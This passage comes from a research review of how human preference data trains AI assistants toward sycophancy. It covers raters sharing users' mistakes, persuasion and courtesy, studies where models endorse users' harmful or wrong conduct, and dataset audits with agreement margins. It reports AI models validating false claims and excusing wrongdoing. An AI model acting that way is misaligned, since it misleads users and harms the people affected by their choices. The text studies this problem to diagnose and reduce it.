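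Suppose a rater who shares the mistake picks the agreeing answer 80% of the time and any other rater picks it 20% of the time. If authors rate the answers to their own messages, P is 0.8 and B is about 1.4. If strangers rate them and 30% of strangers share the mistake, P falls to 0.38 and B to about −0.5, so the reward model learns to favor the correction. But if 70% of strangers share the mistake, P is 0.62 and B is about 0.5, so the reward model still learns to favor agreement. Using strangers as raters would therefore teach the reward model to favor correcting a mistake only when most raters don't share it.

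The conjecture also depends on self-agreement being a large part of the problem, as Shapira and colleagues acknowledge. If most raters follow the better argument, who wrote the message matters much less. The results from Rahman and colleagues suggest that separating writers from raters would help, but the quality of the false answer would matter more.

Nobody appears to have tested the conjecture directly. The closest evidence is a comparison of datasets by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where raters had written the messages themselves, the preferred answer agreed inappropriately more often than the rejected answer, by 2.3 percentage points. The margin was 2.0 points in Chatbot Arena, where raters had also written the messages, and 0.1 points in Community Alignment, where annotators judged answers to some messages they had not written.

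This ordering fits the conjecture but is weak evidence for it, because the datasets also differ in their topics, their instructions to raters and the models that wrote the answers. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, annotators opened some conversations with a message from a fixed list and others with their own, and they wrote every later message themselves. Much of the dataset is therefore author-coupled rather than independently rated, so its small margin probably has some other source.

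The same mixture of fixed openings and openings that annotators wrote themselves would allow a fairer test. If enough of both kinds contain false claims, researchers could compare the same annotators' choices on each. Better still, they could show other people the exact pairs of answers that the openings' writers have already judged, after asking both groups what they believe.

### Which remedy reaches which cause

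Hiring experts as raters should reduce both self-agreement and persuasion, because experts share fewer popular misconceptions and are harder to argue out of what they know. It would not address courtesy, since an expert who thinks a correction is tactless can still choose the agreeable answer. Experts also need enough time, since the students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues had relevant training and still accepted many faulty ones in ten minutes.

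Search tools help unsure raters if they use them. Raters who share the user's mistake may see no need to check, and raters for Bai and colleagues missed dead links that a single click would have exposed. Search tools also don't help when raters already know an answer is false but choose it out of courtesy. If raters looked up the facts and still chose the false answers, courtesy would be the most likely explanation.

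Using separate authors and raters is meant to keep raters from favoring answers that agree with their own views, but it doesn't keep false answers from persuading them. The raters in the misconception experiment were all strangers to the supposed user, and they still sometimes chose the false paragraph. Separation may reduce the influence of courtesy a little, because the rater isn't the person being corrected.

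Sharma and colleagues suggest combining the preferences of more people. This works only when most raters are right. If five independent raters each have a 40% chance of choosing the false answer, a majority vote chooses it 32% of the time. If that chance rises to 60%, the majority chooses it 68% of the time, so voting makes a popular misconception more likely to win. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the related point that when shared working conditions push all the raters in one direction, checking whether they agree with one another won't remove the bias.

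Developers can use rating instructions to reduce the influence of courtesy. Annotators for *Beacon* (2025), a benchmark for sycophancy, had instructions to reward evidence-based reasoning over polish or tone. A rater who follows that rule won't mark down a correction for being blunt, but she can still prefer a false answer that seems better reasoned. Developers can also make the correction in each pair friendly and well explained, so that raters don't have to choose between tact and truth. This may have limits, since the accuracy-first chatbot in Naveed and Fain's study had instructions to be respectful and participants still found it less respectful.

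Persuasion is the hardest of the three to remove, because a better argument for the wrong answer can convince even a rater who is independent, well paid and careful. Rahman and colleagues gave judges two AI advisors who argued for opposite sides and could answer each other. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with two advisors but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with one. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of sessions with two advisors and 22.9% with one. Skeptical judges changed their answers in much the same way with one advisor or two. A preference pair with one agreeing and one correcting answer resembles a very short debate in which neither side gets to reply. Even with three rounds of replies, judges were wrong after about 30% of the debates.

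## Why raters choose answers that support a plan

A rater can check the claim about Sydney with one search, but she can't look up whether the café will make money. She still has to pick one of the two answers, so her choice depends on how they sound, how sensible the plan looks and how much the user seems to want it.

### What a rater can't see

Suppose raters compare answers to 100 messages about plans like the café. Forty of the plans will succeed and sixty will fail, but nobody can tell which, so the raters pick the supportive answer 60% of the time in both groups. The supportive answer wins 24 comparisons on plans that will succeed and 36 on plans that will fail, and the reward model learns to score it about 0.4 higher in both groups. The developer trains the model long before anyone can tell which plans were good.

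Training relies on signals that arrive quickly and often, such as which answer a rater liked. Regret or progress towards a goal shows up weeks or years later, if anyone measures it. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this a credit-assignment problem.

Raters can't see how a plan turns out, which explains why bad support goes uncorrected but not why they favor support in the first place. A rater who knows nothing about a café's prospects could just as easily pick the cautious answer, so something else must lead raters to choose the supportive one more often.

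Part of the reason may be that some of the harm falls on people who aren't rating the answers. If the woman's brother has guaranteed the lease, he will owe the rent when the café fails, but he doesn't compare the two answers. Anderson and colleagues point out that an objective centered on the user's satisfaction mostly leaves out effects on other people.

Raters can also see an objection to a plan as disrespectful. If a user plans to spend her own savings, a rater may feel that the assistant has no business telling her how to spend them. According to face theory, even good advice threatens a person's wish not to be imposed on. The evidence for this is indirect. In Naveed and Fain's chatbot study, participants rated the accuracy-first version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the strongly sycophantic version 4.47, but they were discussing public policy, not their own plans.

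Support can also be hard to recognize. Stanford University (2026) reports that models in one study rarely told users they were "right" and usually expressed approval in neutral, academic language. One user had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, and asked whether this was wrong. The model called the behavior "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship. A rater who skims this answer may mistake it for analysis and miss that it excuses the lie.

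### How often models endorse what people don't

Cheng and colleagues published that study in *Science* in March 2026, with one more experiment than the October 2025 preprint. It first compared 11 models with people. On 3,027 requests for everyday advice, the human advisers (Reddit users and professional columnists) endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models' average rate was 48% higher. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of the actions in 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest conduct, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

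The technology site The Decoder describes one of the milder cases, in which someone hung their trash on a tree in a park without trash cans and asked whether that was acceptable. The top Reddit answer explained that the park had no cans because visitors should take their trash home. GPT-4o's answer described the user's intention to clean up as "commendable" and the lack of cans as unfortunate.

The rates for everyday advice and harmful conduct count only answers that took an explicit position. For a typical model, that left 885 of the 3,027 advice requests and 1,432 of the 6,560 statements. Cheng and colleagues report that they found the same pattern when they counted in other ways.

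The choice of human baseline is harder to defend, since a friend might be gentler than a stranger on Reddit. Meng (2026) questioned the study's methods in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, and Cheng's group conceded in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that any single human baseline is imperfect. People use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outside opinion, and expect different amounts of agreement in each role. The group had chosen judges with no stake in the matter because many users see AI systems as impartial.

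### Experiments on conflicts

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on how people respond to endorsement. In the first two, participants imagined being the poster in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum. The community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all four, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read one reply, which either endorsed the poster's actions or said they were wrong. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI system had written it. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds.

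| Effect of endorsement, in points on a seven-point scale | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
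| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, endorsing replies made people about 25% surer that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologize, improve the situation or change their own behavior. In the imagined disputes, participants also wrote a message to the other person, and about 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsing one. Yet participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality.

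Tone doesn't seem to explain this preference. Endorsement raised the quality ratings, while a warm style had no significant effect on them. Participants also didn't recognize the endorsement as flattery. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues note that people described the endorsing model as "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disapproving one.

Each participant saw only one reply, but the ratings allow a rough estimate of how often raters would prefer an endorsing reply to a disapproving one. The margin of error for the live chats implies that quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen endorsing chat would score higher than a randomly chosen disapproving one about 59% of the time. That corresponds to a Bradley-Terry score difference of nearly 0.4, about the same as in the example of the 100 plans.

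This estimate applies to a choice between endorsement and condemnation. The disapproving chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and few people would enjoy talking to it. The study had no neutral condition, partly because participants often read neutral replies as approval. It also dealt with things people had already done to someone else, which a rater can judge better than next year's café sales.

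### Support against a neutral answer

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people describe a personal situation and discuss it briefly with three unlabeled versions of GPT-4o. One affirmed the user's views, one stayed impartial and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the affirming version, compared with 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

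In a separate experiment with 391 people, the affirming version beat the neutral one on emotional support and on recognizing the user's strengths, but not on practical advice or new perspectives. These raters apparently preferred how the conversation felt. Ibrahim and colleagues made the neutral version by having the model remove any validating or affirming language in a second pass. Because this removed both sympathy for the user's feelings and approval of the user's choices, the raters may have preferred the affirming version for either one.

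The neutral comparison also casts some doubt on how much endorsement distorts people's judgment. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, a single affirming conversation did not make people blame the other party more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral one did. Part of the difference in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues may therefore come from disapproval making people more contrite. This is only a possibility, because the two sets of experiments measured different outcomes.

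The appeal of support also has a limit. The 1,500 participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* showed no demand for extra sycophancy, and on a five-point scale they rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one. These differences are tiny, and the ordinary version already offered 63% more arguments for the participant's first inclination than against it. Most of the participants' choices, such as how to divide money among investments, were also far less personal than a conflict with a friend.

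### Endorsement that raters overlook

A rater can also choose an answer that endorses a plan without wanting the endorsement. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) collected 2,991 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. GPT-5.6 answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other AI models scored nearly 9,000 answers for nine behaviors, marking first whether each was present and then how strong it was.

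A factor analysis, which looks for behaviors that tend to occur together, reduced the nine to three groups.

| Group | Behaviors | Friend, compared with no instructions | Therapist, compared with no instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Validating feelings, calming, affirming the user's worth | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframe | Offering another interpretation, explaining the psychology, disputing the user's view of who is to blame | −0.08 | +0.22 |
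| Endorse | Agreeing about who is to blame, treating the user's guesses as fact, intensifying the emotion | +0.21 | −0.10 |

The shifts are in standard deviations. Both roles made the answers more soothing, but the friend role made them endorse the user's account more, and the therapist role made them endorse it less. Across all the answers, the correlation between Soothe and Endorse was 0.04, so how comforting an answer is barely predicts whether it endorses the user's account.

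"Endorse" here means accepting the user's reading of events, as in "They clearly don't respect you," an example from the scoring guide. This differs slightly from supporting a plan, but people often base plans on such readings. Suppose the woman with the café plan had written that her manager was blocking her promotion out of spite. An answer that confirmed the spite as fact would strengthen her case for leaving, even if it didn't mention the café.

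Chi and colleagues recruited 94 American adults to see what ordinary raters notice. Each read one post and its three answers in random order, without knowing that a model had written the answers or which role had produced each one. The raters marked the nine behaviors in each answer and scored the answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and desirability. About three raters judged each of the 90 answers, and two annotators with clinical training separately coded 60 of them.

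The two experts agreed on 30 instances of Endorse behaviors, and a majority of lay raters caught 18 of them (60%). With so few instances, the true rate could plausibly be from 42% to 75%. Lay raters caught 86% of the Soothe behaviors that both experts found and 67% of the Reframe behaviors. They seldom reported endorsement where the experts saw none, so they were mostly missing it rather than guessing at random.

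The lay raters found the roles about equally helpful. The average rating was 2.73 with no instructions, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. Chi and colleagues decided in advance to treat the friend and the therapist as equivalent if they differed by less than half a point. That limit is generous, because the two roles differed by only about 0.3 standard deviations in endorsement across all the answers. The estimated difference in helpfulness was 0.10 points in the friend's favor, with a range from 0.08 behind to 0.27 ahead, so any overall penalty for the friend would be small. But the roles differed in other ways too, so raters might have disliked the friend's endorsement and liked something else about the answer. A cleaner test would compare endorsing and non-endorsing answers written in the same role.

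If raters don't notice endorsement, their choices neither reward nor penalize it, and the model keeps its existing tendency to endorse. Endorsement can then increase only if it accompanies something raters like. The correlation of 0.04 suggests that soothing language needn't come with more endorsement, but a friend-like manner might. A developer who trains an assistant to sound like a friend could therefore get more endorsement even if no rater preferred answers for it.

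The raters in this study were also judging a stranger's troubles. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, people discussed their own troubles, and they did rate endorsement higher. One possible explanation for both results is that onlookers miss mild endorsement, while people with a stake in the matter react to an explicit judgment against them.

### How far a defense of support reaches

Raters are sometimes right to reward support. A person who is nervous about a sound plan may need encouragement more than another list of risks, and Chi and colleagues accept that agreement can be right when someone really has treated the user unfairly. A rater also has good reason to defer to the user's values. If she would never risk her own savings on a café, marking down every answer that accepts the risk would impose her caution on someone who doesn't share it. Even Anderson and colleagues, who want assistants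 to push back more, think an objection should come with a reason and that the user should be able to overrule it. They cite research showing that heavy-handed guidance provokes resistance.

Supportive answers can also be informative. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, people who talked to the ordinary, mildly sycophantic chatbot ended up further from their first inclination than people who decided alone. The choices of people who initially leaned in opposite directions moved about 0.2 standard deviations closer together. The chatbot also made people slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. It apparently mentioned enough things they had overlooked to outweigh its bias, and a little flattery may have made them more willing to listen.

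This defense covers the parts of a decision that belong to the user, which are her values and the final choice. It doesn't cover her chance of losing her savings, which depends on whether customers come and not on how much she wants the café. A rater who prefers the answer that promises steady weekday trade is accepting a forecast, perhaps because it is pleasant, rather than deferring to anyone's values.

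Deference is also a weaker justification when someone else bears the consequences, such as the brother who guaranteed the lease, because that person has values too. In the disputes that Cheng and colleagues used, the community thought the user had wronged another person, so respect for the user's preferences is a poor reason to rate the endorsing reply higher. That reply was also less likely to mention the other person.

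The argument that people want support for their plans is also weaker than it looks. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what they hoped to get from a conversation about a personal situation, either with someone close to them or with an AI system. Those asked about an AI system placed much less importance on emotional support and affirmation, but the two groups valued practical advice and new perspectives about equally. People still picked the affirming chatbot when they tried it, mainly because they felt understood. An assistant can make someone feel understood without approving of their plan, however. GPT-5.6 did something like this when instructed to answer as a therapist, soothing more and endorsing less than it did without instructions.

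If raters wanted only warmth and respect, they should rate a warm, respectful objection as highly as an endorsement. The experiment by Cheng and colleagues that varied tone comes closest to testing this, and participants still rated endorsement higher. But its objections told people that they had behaved badly, which is harsher than saying "It's your money and your decision, but I'd keep the job until you've seen a year of accounts from a similar café." None of these experiments compared an objection like this with an equally warm endorsement of a plan that put only the user's own money at risk.

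### Trained raters, narrower questions and later ratings

Training should help raters notice endorsement, though it won't make the judgment easy. The two experts in the study by Chi and colleagues reached 0.80 for Soothe but only 0.40 for Endorse, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Individual lay raters were far less consistent, with a reliability of 0.08 for Endorse on a related scale. The right training also depends on the plan. A counselor may notice that an answer treats a guess about a spiteful manager as fact, but an accountant is more likely to see that the café's rent is too high.

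Developers can also replace the general question of which answer is better with questions about particular behaviors. For a plan, they could ask:

- Does the answer present a forecast as a fact?
- Does it mention the most serious risk?
- Does it consider anyone else who would bear the cost?

A rater can answer these questions without knowing how the café will do, so they avoid much of the problem of unseen outcomes. They probably work best when raters are trained. The lay raters in the study by Chi and colleagues had specific questions about all nine behaviors and still missed 40% of the endorsements that both experts found.

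Anderson and colleagues propose a more direct approach, which is to judge assistants by delayed outcomes such as clarity, regret and progress towards the user's goals. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks, during which those with a chatbot had 12 conversations. These were mostly about possibly unwise things the person was considering or had already done, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the affirming chatbot found the conversations more helpful than people with the neutral one, and were more inclined to act on the advice. Over the three weeks, however, they reported slightly less satisfaction with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

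Throughout the study, people with the affirming chatbot kept rating their conversations favorably, so asking a user a month later whether the advice was good might just collect the same approval again. Questions about the user's life, such as whether she regrets the lease or has repaid her brother, are more likely to reveal a problem. Even then, one user's reply is weak evidence about the advice. A café can fail because of roadworks, and its owner never finds out what would have happened if the assistant had told her to wait. Nobody in the three-week study could have noticed a difference of 0.19 points in their own life, and the researchers found it only by assigning people to chatbots at random and comparing the groups. Delayed ratings are therefore better suited to comparing two trained assistants than to labeling individual preference pairs.

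Anderson and colleagues would also let users opt into a role for the assistant, including a coach that challenges them. This respects the user's right to choose, but the coach would reach only those who want to be challenged. In the experiment where people tried all three chatbots, most picked the one that affirmed them, even though they had just talked to one that questioned their views.

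## What existing preference datasets reward

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers wrote the answers or instructed a model how to write them. Developers train instead on large collections of ordinary messages, each with two or more answers and a record of which one won. The record omits the reason for each choice, so researchers have to label the answers afterwards and check which labels are more common among the winners. Three such audits are relevant to the difference between facts and decisions, and all three used AI models to label the answers.

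### Where the choices come from

The audits draw mainly on three public datasets: HH-RLHF, which is Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, Chatbot Arena, and Meta's Community Alignment.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | 115 paid workers | Visitors to the website | 3,603 paid annotators in five countries |
| What they choose between | Two replies | Two answers, usually from different models | Four answers, most of them written to express different values |
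| What they are asked for | The more helpful reply, in the helpfulness half | The answer they prefer | A choice based only on their own opinions, preferences and values |
| Messages with a factual claim | 92% | 86% | 59% |
| Messages about the user's own actions or work | 48% | 64% | 69% |
| Messages with a moral or interpersonal claim | 13% | 18% | 30% |

The last three rows count only messages that contain some claim, and one message can fall into several rows.

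*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that answers drawn separately from a model tend to express the same values, so raters don't get to choose between different ones. Meta's researchers therefore asked a single model to write several answers at once "that represent diverse values". A person who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" might see one answer that draws on faith and another that is secular. If both are equally supportive, the choice between them doesn't show whether the person prefers supportive answers.

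The task itself can also shape the preferences that raters report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that raters often make up a preference on the spot from cues in the task. In the preference data they examined, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of messages.

### Which qualities go with winning

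Sharma and colleagues carried out the earliest of the three audits, in 2023, on 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness, assertiveness and agreement with the user. Each feature φ is +1 if answer A has more of it, −1 if answer B does and 0 if they are level. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression. It uses the same formula that links a reward model's scores to raters' choices, but makes the score difference d a sum of named features:

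d = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃

Each weight α measures how much a feature helps an answer to win when the other features are level.

The regression correctly predicted the preferred answer in 71.3% of pairs it had not seen. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, reached about 72%, so the 23 labels captured most of what a far larger model could learn from the pairs. Even the strongest features raised an answer's chance of winning only from 50% to about 56%, a score difference of 0.24. One of these was matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. It remained among the strongest when the researchers left out part of the data or dropped other features, although assertiveness sometimes predicted choices better. Truthful answers were also more likely to win.

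The audit treated empathy, politeness and friendliness as separate features, so the effect of agreement isn't simply an effect of warmth, to the extent that GPT-4 could tell them apart. But the audit doesn't distinguish agreement on facts from support for decisions. GPT-4 had to pick the answer that agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", so accepting Sydney as the capital and applauding the café would both count.

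The regression also can't show whether raters reward agreement when the user is wrong. For an answer that repeats a user's mistake, the formula adds the expected gain from matching the user's belief to the expected loss from being less truthful, with no separate term for agreeing with something false. The agreement feature could therefore have a positive coefficient even if raters liked agreement only when the user was right.

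### Validation, hedging and framing

Cheng and colleagues audited preference data with three of the measures from their *ELEPHANT* benchmark. They used GPT-4o to mark whether each answer validated the user, gave only indirect guidance or accepted the user's framing without question. They labeled answers to 1,445 requests for personal advice, about two-thirds from the PRISM dataset and the rest from LMSys and UltraFeedback. They also labeled 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, half of them from its harmlessness data, where many messages try to provoke a harmful reply.

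| Share of answers with each label (preferred / rejected) | Validates | Indirect | Accepts framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice requests | 38% / 33% | 58% / 54% | 18% / 19% |
| HH-RLHF, all | 5% / 4% | 47% / 41% | 55% / 55% |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness half | 4% / 4% | 45% / 51% | 79% / 60% |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness half | 6% / 4% | 49% / 31% | 31% / 49% |

On the advice requests, preferred answers were significantly more validating (by 5 percentage points) and more indirect (by 4). These differences are small, especially since the researchers compared the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one for most requests, which should make any difference easier to see. UltraFeedback's scores come from an AI model, but the dataset supplied fewer than 100 of the requests.

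Neither measure is quite decision support, since an answer can validate feelings or hedge without endorsing a plan.

Accepting the user's framing is more relevant here, because the framing can contain a false premise or a doubtful plan. Cheng and colleagues found no significant difference in how often preferred and rejected answers accepted the framing, either in the advice requests or in HH-RLHF as a whole. But the two halves of HH-RLHF show large differences in opposite directions, which cancel out when combined. In the harmlessness half, preferred answers accepted the framing less often, which the researchers attribute to refusals. In the helpfulness half, preferred answers accepted it 79% of the time, compared with 60% for rejected answers.

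That 19-point gap is larger than any effect on the advice requests, but it isn't good evidence of sycophancy, because most ordinary requests rest on sound premises. If someone asks how to fix a flat tire, explaining how accepts the framing and is also more useful than questioning whether the tire is flat. To distinguish sycophancy from usefulness, an audit has to record whether the premise was sound.

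### Recording whether the user was right

Bhattacharjee and colleagues added this step in October 2026. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of the three datasets and kept the ones where the user made at least one claim. An AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, then gave each claim one of seven validity labels.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Accurate and well supported | The Earth orbits the Sun |
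| Partially valid | True in part, but missing an important qualification | Cutting all carbs is the healthiest diet |
| Invalid | Evidence refutes it | The Great Wall of China is visible from space |
| Unsupported | Could have evidence behind it, but lacks it | Turmeric cures arthritis |
| Contested | Experts or reasonable people disagree | Remote work is more productive |
| Religious or value-based | Rests on faith or values, so evidence can't settle it | A belief about what God wants |
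| Unverifiable | Concerns the user's own experience | My boss yelled at me today |

The grader next placed each answer on a seven-step scale of agreeability: strong challenge (0), soft challenge (1), clarifying question (2), neutral (3), omission of a relevant concern (4), implicit validation (5) and explicit validation (6). For the claim about Sydney, the café answer that agreed would score 6, and the one that corrected it would score close to 0.

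To summarize many pairs, the researchers used a win-loss margin. If S⁺ is the agreeability of the preferred answer and S⁻ that of the answer it beat, then

margin = P(S⁺ > S⁻) − P(S⁺ < S⁻).

A margin of zero means the more agreeable answer loses as often as it wins. The size of the difference between two scores doesn't matter, so beating a neutral answer counts as much as beating a blunt correction. For Community Alignment, the chosen answer was compared with each of the three others.

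| Dataset | Margin | Winner more agreeable | Winner less agreeable | Equal | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | 35.5% | 24.9% | 39.6% | 18,060 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | 28.4% | 19.8% | 51.8% | 12,759 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | 15.8% | 14.3% | 69.8% | 32,891 |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. These percentages correspond to score differences of about 0.36 and 0.1. Since raters favoured the more agreeable answer about equally in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF has a larger margin only because its answers differ in agreeability more often.

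The researchers repeated these calculations with two other AI graders, and every margin stayed positive. But the graders often disagreed about individual pairs of answers. Any two graders agreed on which answer was more agreeable, or that neither was, only 54% to 61% of the time. The overall direction still looks reliable, but the breakdown by type of claim deserves more caution because it depends on one grader.

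### Facts, conduct and moral judgments

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also sorted the comparisons by the subject of the user's claims. The results most relevant to facts and decisions are these margins, in percentage points:

| Validity and subject | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
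| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Unverifiable, user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

When the user was right, raters favored agreement to about the same degree for facts and for the user's own conduct. We would expect this from sensible raters, since it is a mistake to correct a true claim or object to sound work.

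On contested claims, raters in all three datasets favored agreement by a larger margin on moral and interpersonal questions than on factual ones, and in Chatbot Arena the margin was more than twice as large. This fits the idea that raters reward support more when they can't check whether it is right. But contested factual claims have no settled answer either, so this can't be the whole explanation. Moral questions also tend to involve the user personally, and a voter who has just described a quarrel with a sister has more reason to mind an objection than one who asked about remote work.

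The results for invalid moral claims are harder to interpret. The label "invalid" means that evidence refutes a claim, which seldom applies to a moral judgment. The researchers appear to have labeled each message by its least valid claim but allowed it several subjects. A user might write that vaccines cause autism and that her sister is therefore a bad mother for vaccinating her children. This message would count as both invalid and moral, although the refuted part is factual. The margin of +23.4 in Chatbot Arena may therefore include much agreement with false facts. The −2.3 in Community Alignment is too close to zero to show that raters there prefer an objection.

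### The missing figure for false facts

The margin for invalid factual claims would be the most direct test of factual agreement, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues report it only for the American annotators in Community Alignment. The more agreeable answer won 29.3% of 375 comparisons and lost 19.2%, a margin of +10.1 percentage points. For valid factual claims, their margin was only +3.4 points.

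These annotators apparently favored agreement to about the same degree whether or not the user was right. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time when the claim was true and 60% when it was false. Including ties makes the annotators seem to reward agreement more when the user was wrong, mostly because nearly every answer accepts a true claim, so 80% of the comparisons on valid claims were ties, against 51% on invalid ones. The sample is small. The 375 comparisons come from 125 choices among four answers, so the margin of error is roughly 7 to 12 points and the true preference for agreement could be near zero.

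The evidence for the other two datasets is indirect. When a message contained an invalid claim but the user seemed open to correction, voters in Chatbot Arena leaned slightly towards the correction (a margin of −3.5), while the workers who produced HH-RLHF still leaned towards agreement (+6.7). These figures probably concern mostly false facts, because about nine in ten messages in these datasets include a factual claim.

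One result from the American annotators doesn't fit a general preference for decision support. On contested claims about the user's own actions or work, they chose the less agreeable answer more often, by a margin of −7.8. This may be the published figure closest to a rating of a plan whose merit is uncertain. On invalid claims about the same subject, the margin was +7.0, but it was based on only 62 choices.

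### How far this weakens the usual explanation

Bhattacharjee and colleagues think their results weaken the usual explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement. Most comparisons were ties or close to even, the margins were often largest where agreement was warranted, and the results for unwarranted agreement differed between datasets.

The figures for unwarranted objections support this view. Preferred answers contained such objections less often than rejected ones, by 4.1 points in Chatbot Arena, 2.5 in HH-RLHF and 0.7 in Community Alignment. Each gap is larger than the corresponding preference for unwarranted agreement, which was at most 2.3 points. Some of the apparent preference for agreement is therefore a reasonable dislike of being wrongly corrected.

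But the researchers also warn that preference data can train a model to agree with false claims, even if raters mostly favor agreement because the claims are true. Suppose 90 of 100 messages contain a true claim, and raters pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time. The other ten contain a false claim, and raters pick the agreeing answer 40% of the time. Over all 100 messages, the agreeing answer wins 58% of the time. A reward model that can't distinguish true claims from false ones would score the agreeing answer about 0.3 higher on every message, including the ten where most raters preferred the correction.

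Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest auditing the data by type of claim and reweighting it before training, so that cases needing correction carry more weight. This could work well for claims about capitals or vaccines. To do the same for plans, someone would first have to decide which plans deserved an objection.

The way a dataset is collected seems to matter too. The English part of Community Alignment alone had a margin of +0.7, so the dataset's many languages don't explain its small margin. Its deliberately varied answers are a more likely cause. They probably produced many of the ties, and even when two answers differed in agreeability, annotators may have cared more about the values each one expressed. The datasets also differ in other ways, so we can't tell from these figures which difference caused the small margin.

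High stakes had no consistent effect either. The margin was larger for high-stakes messages than for low-stakes ones in Chatbot Arena (16.3 versus 7.8) but smaller in HH-RLHF (2.9 versus 12.5). Chatbot Arena users voting on answers to their own serious problems may want reassurance more than HH-RLHF's paid workers, who were playing the part of a user. This is only a guess, because the two datasets also contain different kinds of messages.

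### What the labels leave out

All of these results depend on how well AI models label agreement. In a check on 299 answers, the grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time. In all 24 disagreements, the grader labeled an answer as inappropriate agreement and the human majority did not. The grader therefore probably overstates how common such agreement is, though this matters less when comparing two answers to the same message. It would be more worrying if the grader made the same mistake as the user and so labeled a false claim as valid.

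None of the audits measures support for future plans separately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a category called "user's actions and outputs" that covers plans and decisions as well as creative and intellectual work, so praise for a poem is grouped with help for a user who wants to borrow $50,000 to invest in cryptocurrency. Some plans fall into other categories. One of their examples is a tenant whose daughter became ill after the landlord ignored black mold, and who wants to ruin the landlord's ratings from several fake accounts. They class this plan as moral and interpersonal.

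The researchers acknowledge that scoring against a reference doesn't extend to advice, taste or values when no reference exists, as with the café plan.

The audits also don't measure how much the suspect pairs change an assistant, because none of the three research groups trained one model on a full dataset and another on the same data without those pairs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model in a separate experiment, but its rewards came from an AI judge with written rubrics instead of from the human choices they had audited.

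## How reward models learn the two preferences and training enlarges them

The dataset audits don't show how much a slight preference among raters changes an assistant's behavior. The preference affects the assistant only if the reward model learns it and training on the reward model's scores then changes the assistant's answers. Shapira and colleagues analyze both steps mathematically for messages that express a false belief. Their results explain how the same 55% preference can change an assistant's behavior a lot on one message and hardly at all on another.

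### The comparisons that teach agreement

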